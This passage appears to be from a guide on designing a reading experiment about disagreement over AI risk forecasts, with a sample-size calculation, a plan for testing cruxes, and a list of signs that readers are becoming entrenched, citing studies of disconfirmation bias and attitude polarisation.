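- R² is the share of the variation in final answers that first answers and personal details predict. In the death penalty experiment by Guess and Coppock, models that also included what people had read explained between 25% and 47% within each camp. Ruth and Omar use 40%.

n = 4 × 7.84 × 4 × 0.6 / 0.25 ≈ 301.1

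Each group needs 302 people, after rounding up. With four groups in each of two camps, that makes 2,416. If a fifth drop out before the last survey, the researchers have to recruit 3,020. To detect a change half as large, they would need four times as many.

Testing the cruxes requires no additional participants. Each camp will name 1,208 claims, and the 302 people in the other camp who read neither story can judge four each. The trial could then detect a rise in the share of confirmed cruxes from 20% among people who read neither story to about 27% among those who read both.

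If the gap stays the same but opponents confirm more of the cruxes, the stories have helped people find where they disagree without settling the disagreement, which is what Ruth wanted. If the gap narrows but opponents confirm the same share of cruxes, the stories have persuaded people without helping them explain what divided them.

There aren't enough AI experts for a trial of this size, since the 2023 collaboration had 22 participants. Ruth and Omar would have to recruit from the public and report results separately for people who already knew the arguments well. Even those readers would have less to lose by changing their minds than someone who has defended a figure of 3% in print.

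### Signs of entrenchment

An organiser with twenty readers can't measure a change of half a doubling, but can still watch for signs that people are digging in:

- A reader finds many more faults in the rival story than in their own side's. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people examine uncongenial arguments for longer and judge them weaker. This is common and doesn't prove that anyone has hardened. The organiser can ask whether the reader would accept the same kind of step in a story they liked.
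- Confidence rises but the reader can't name anything they learned.
- A reader says that the exercise changed their mind, but their written forecasts are the same or have moved the other way.
- People keep restating their positions. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, found evidence that repetition itself accounts for some of the polarisation in group discussions. Omar should explain his 3% once, then spend the rest of the meeting on Ruth's questions.
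- Readers want to know which camp an event favours before they say how likely it is. The organiser can remove the writers' names and ask about each event separately.
- A reader accepts that their crux has gone against them, keeps the same estimate and offers a new crux. Once may be an honest discovery about their own beliefs. If it happens three times, the organiser should ask them to write down what would lower their confidence before anyone shows them more evidence.
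- Members of one camp stop replying. If the six most sceptical readers leave halfway through, the average estimate of those who remain will rise even if nobody has changed their mind, so the organiser should compare only people who answered both times and ask the others why they left.
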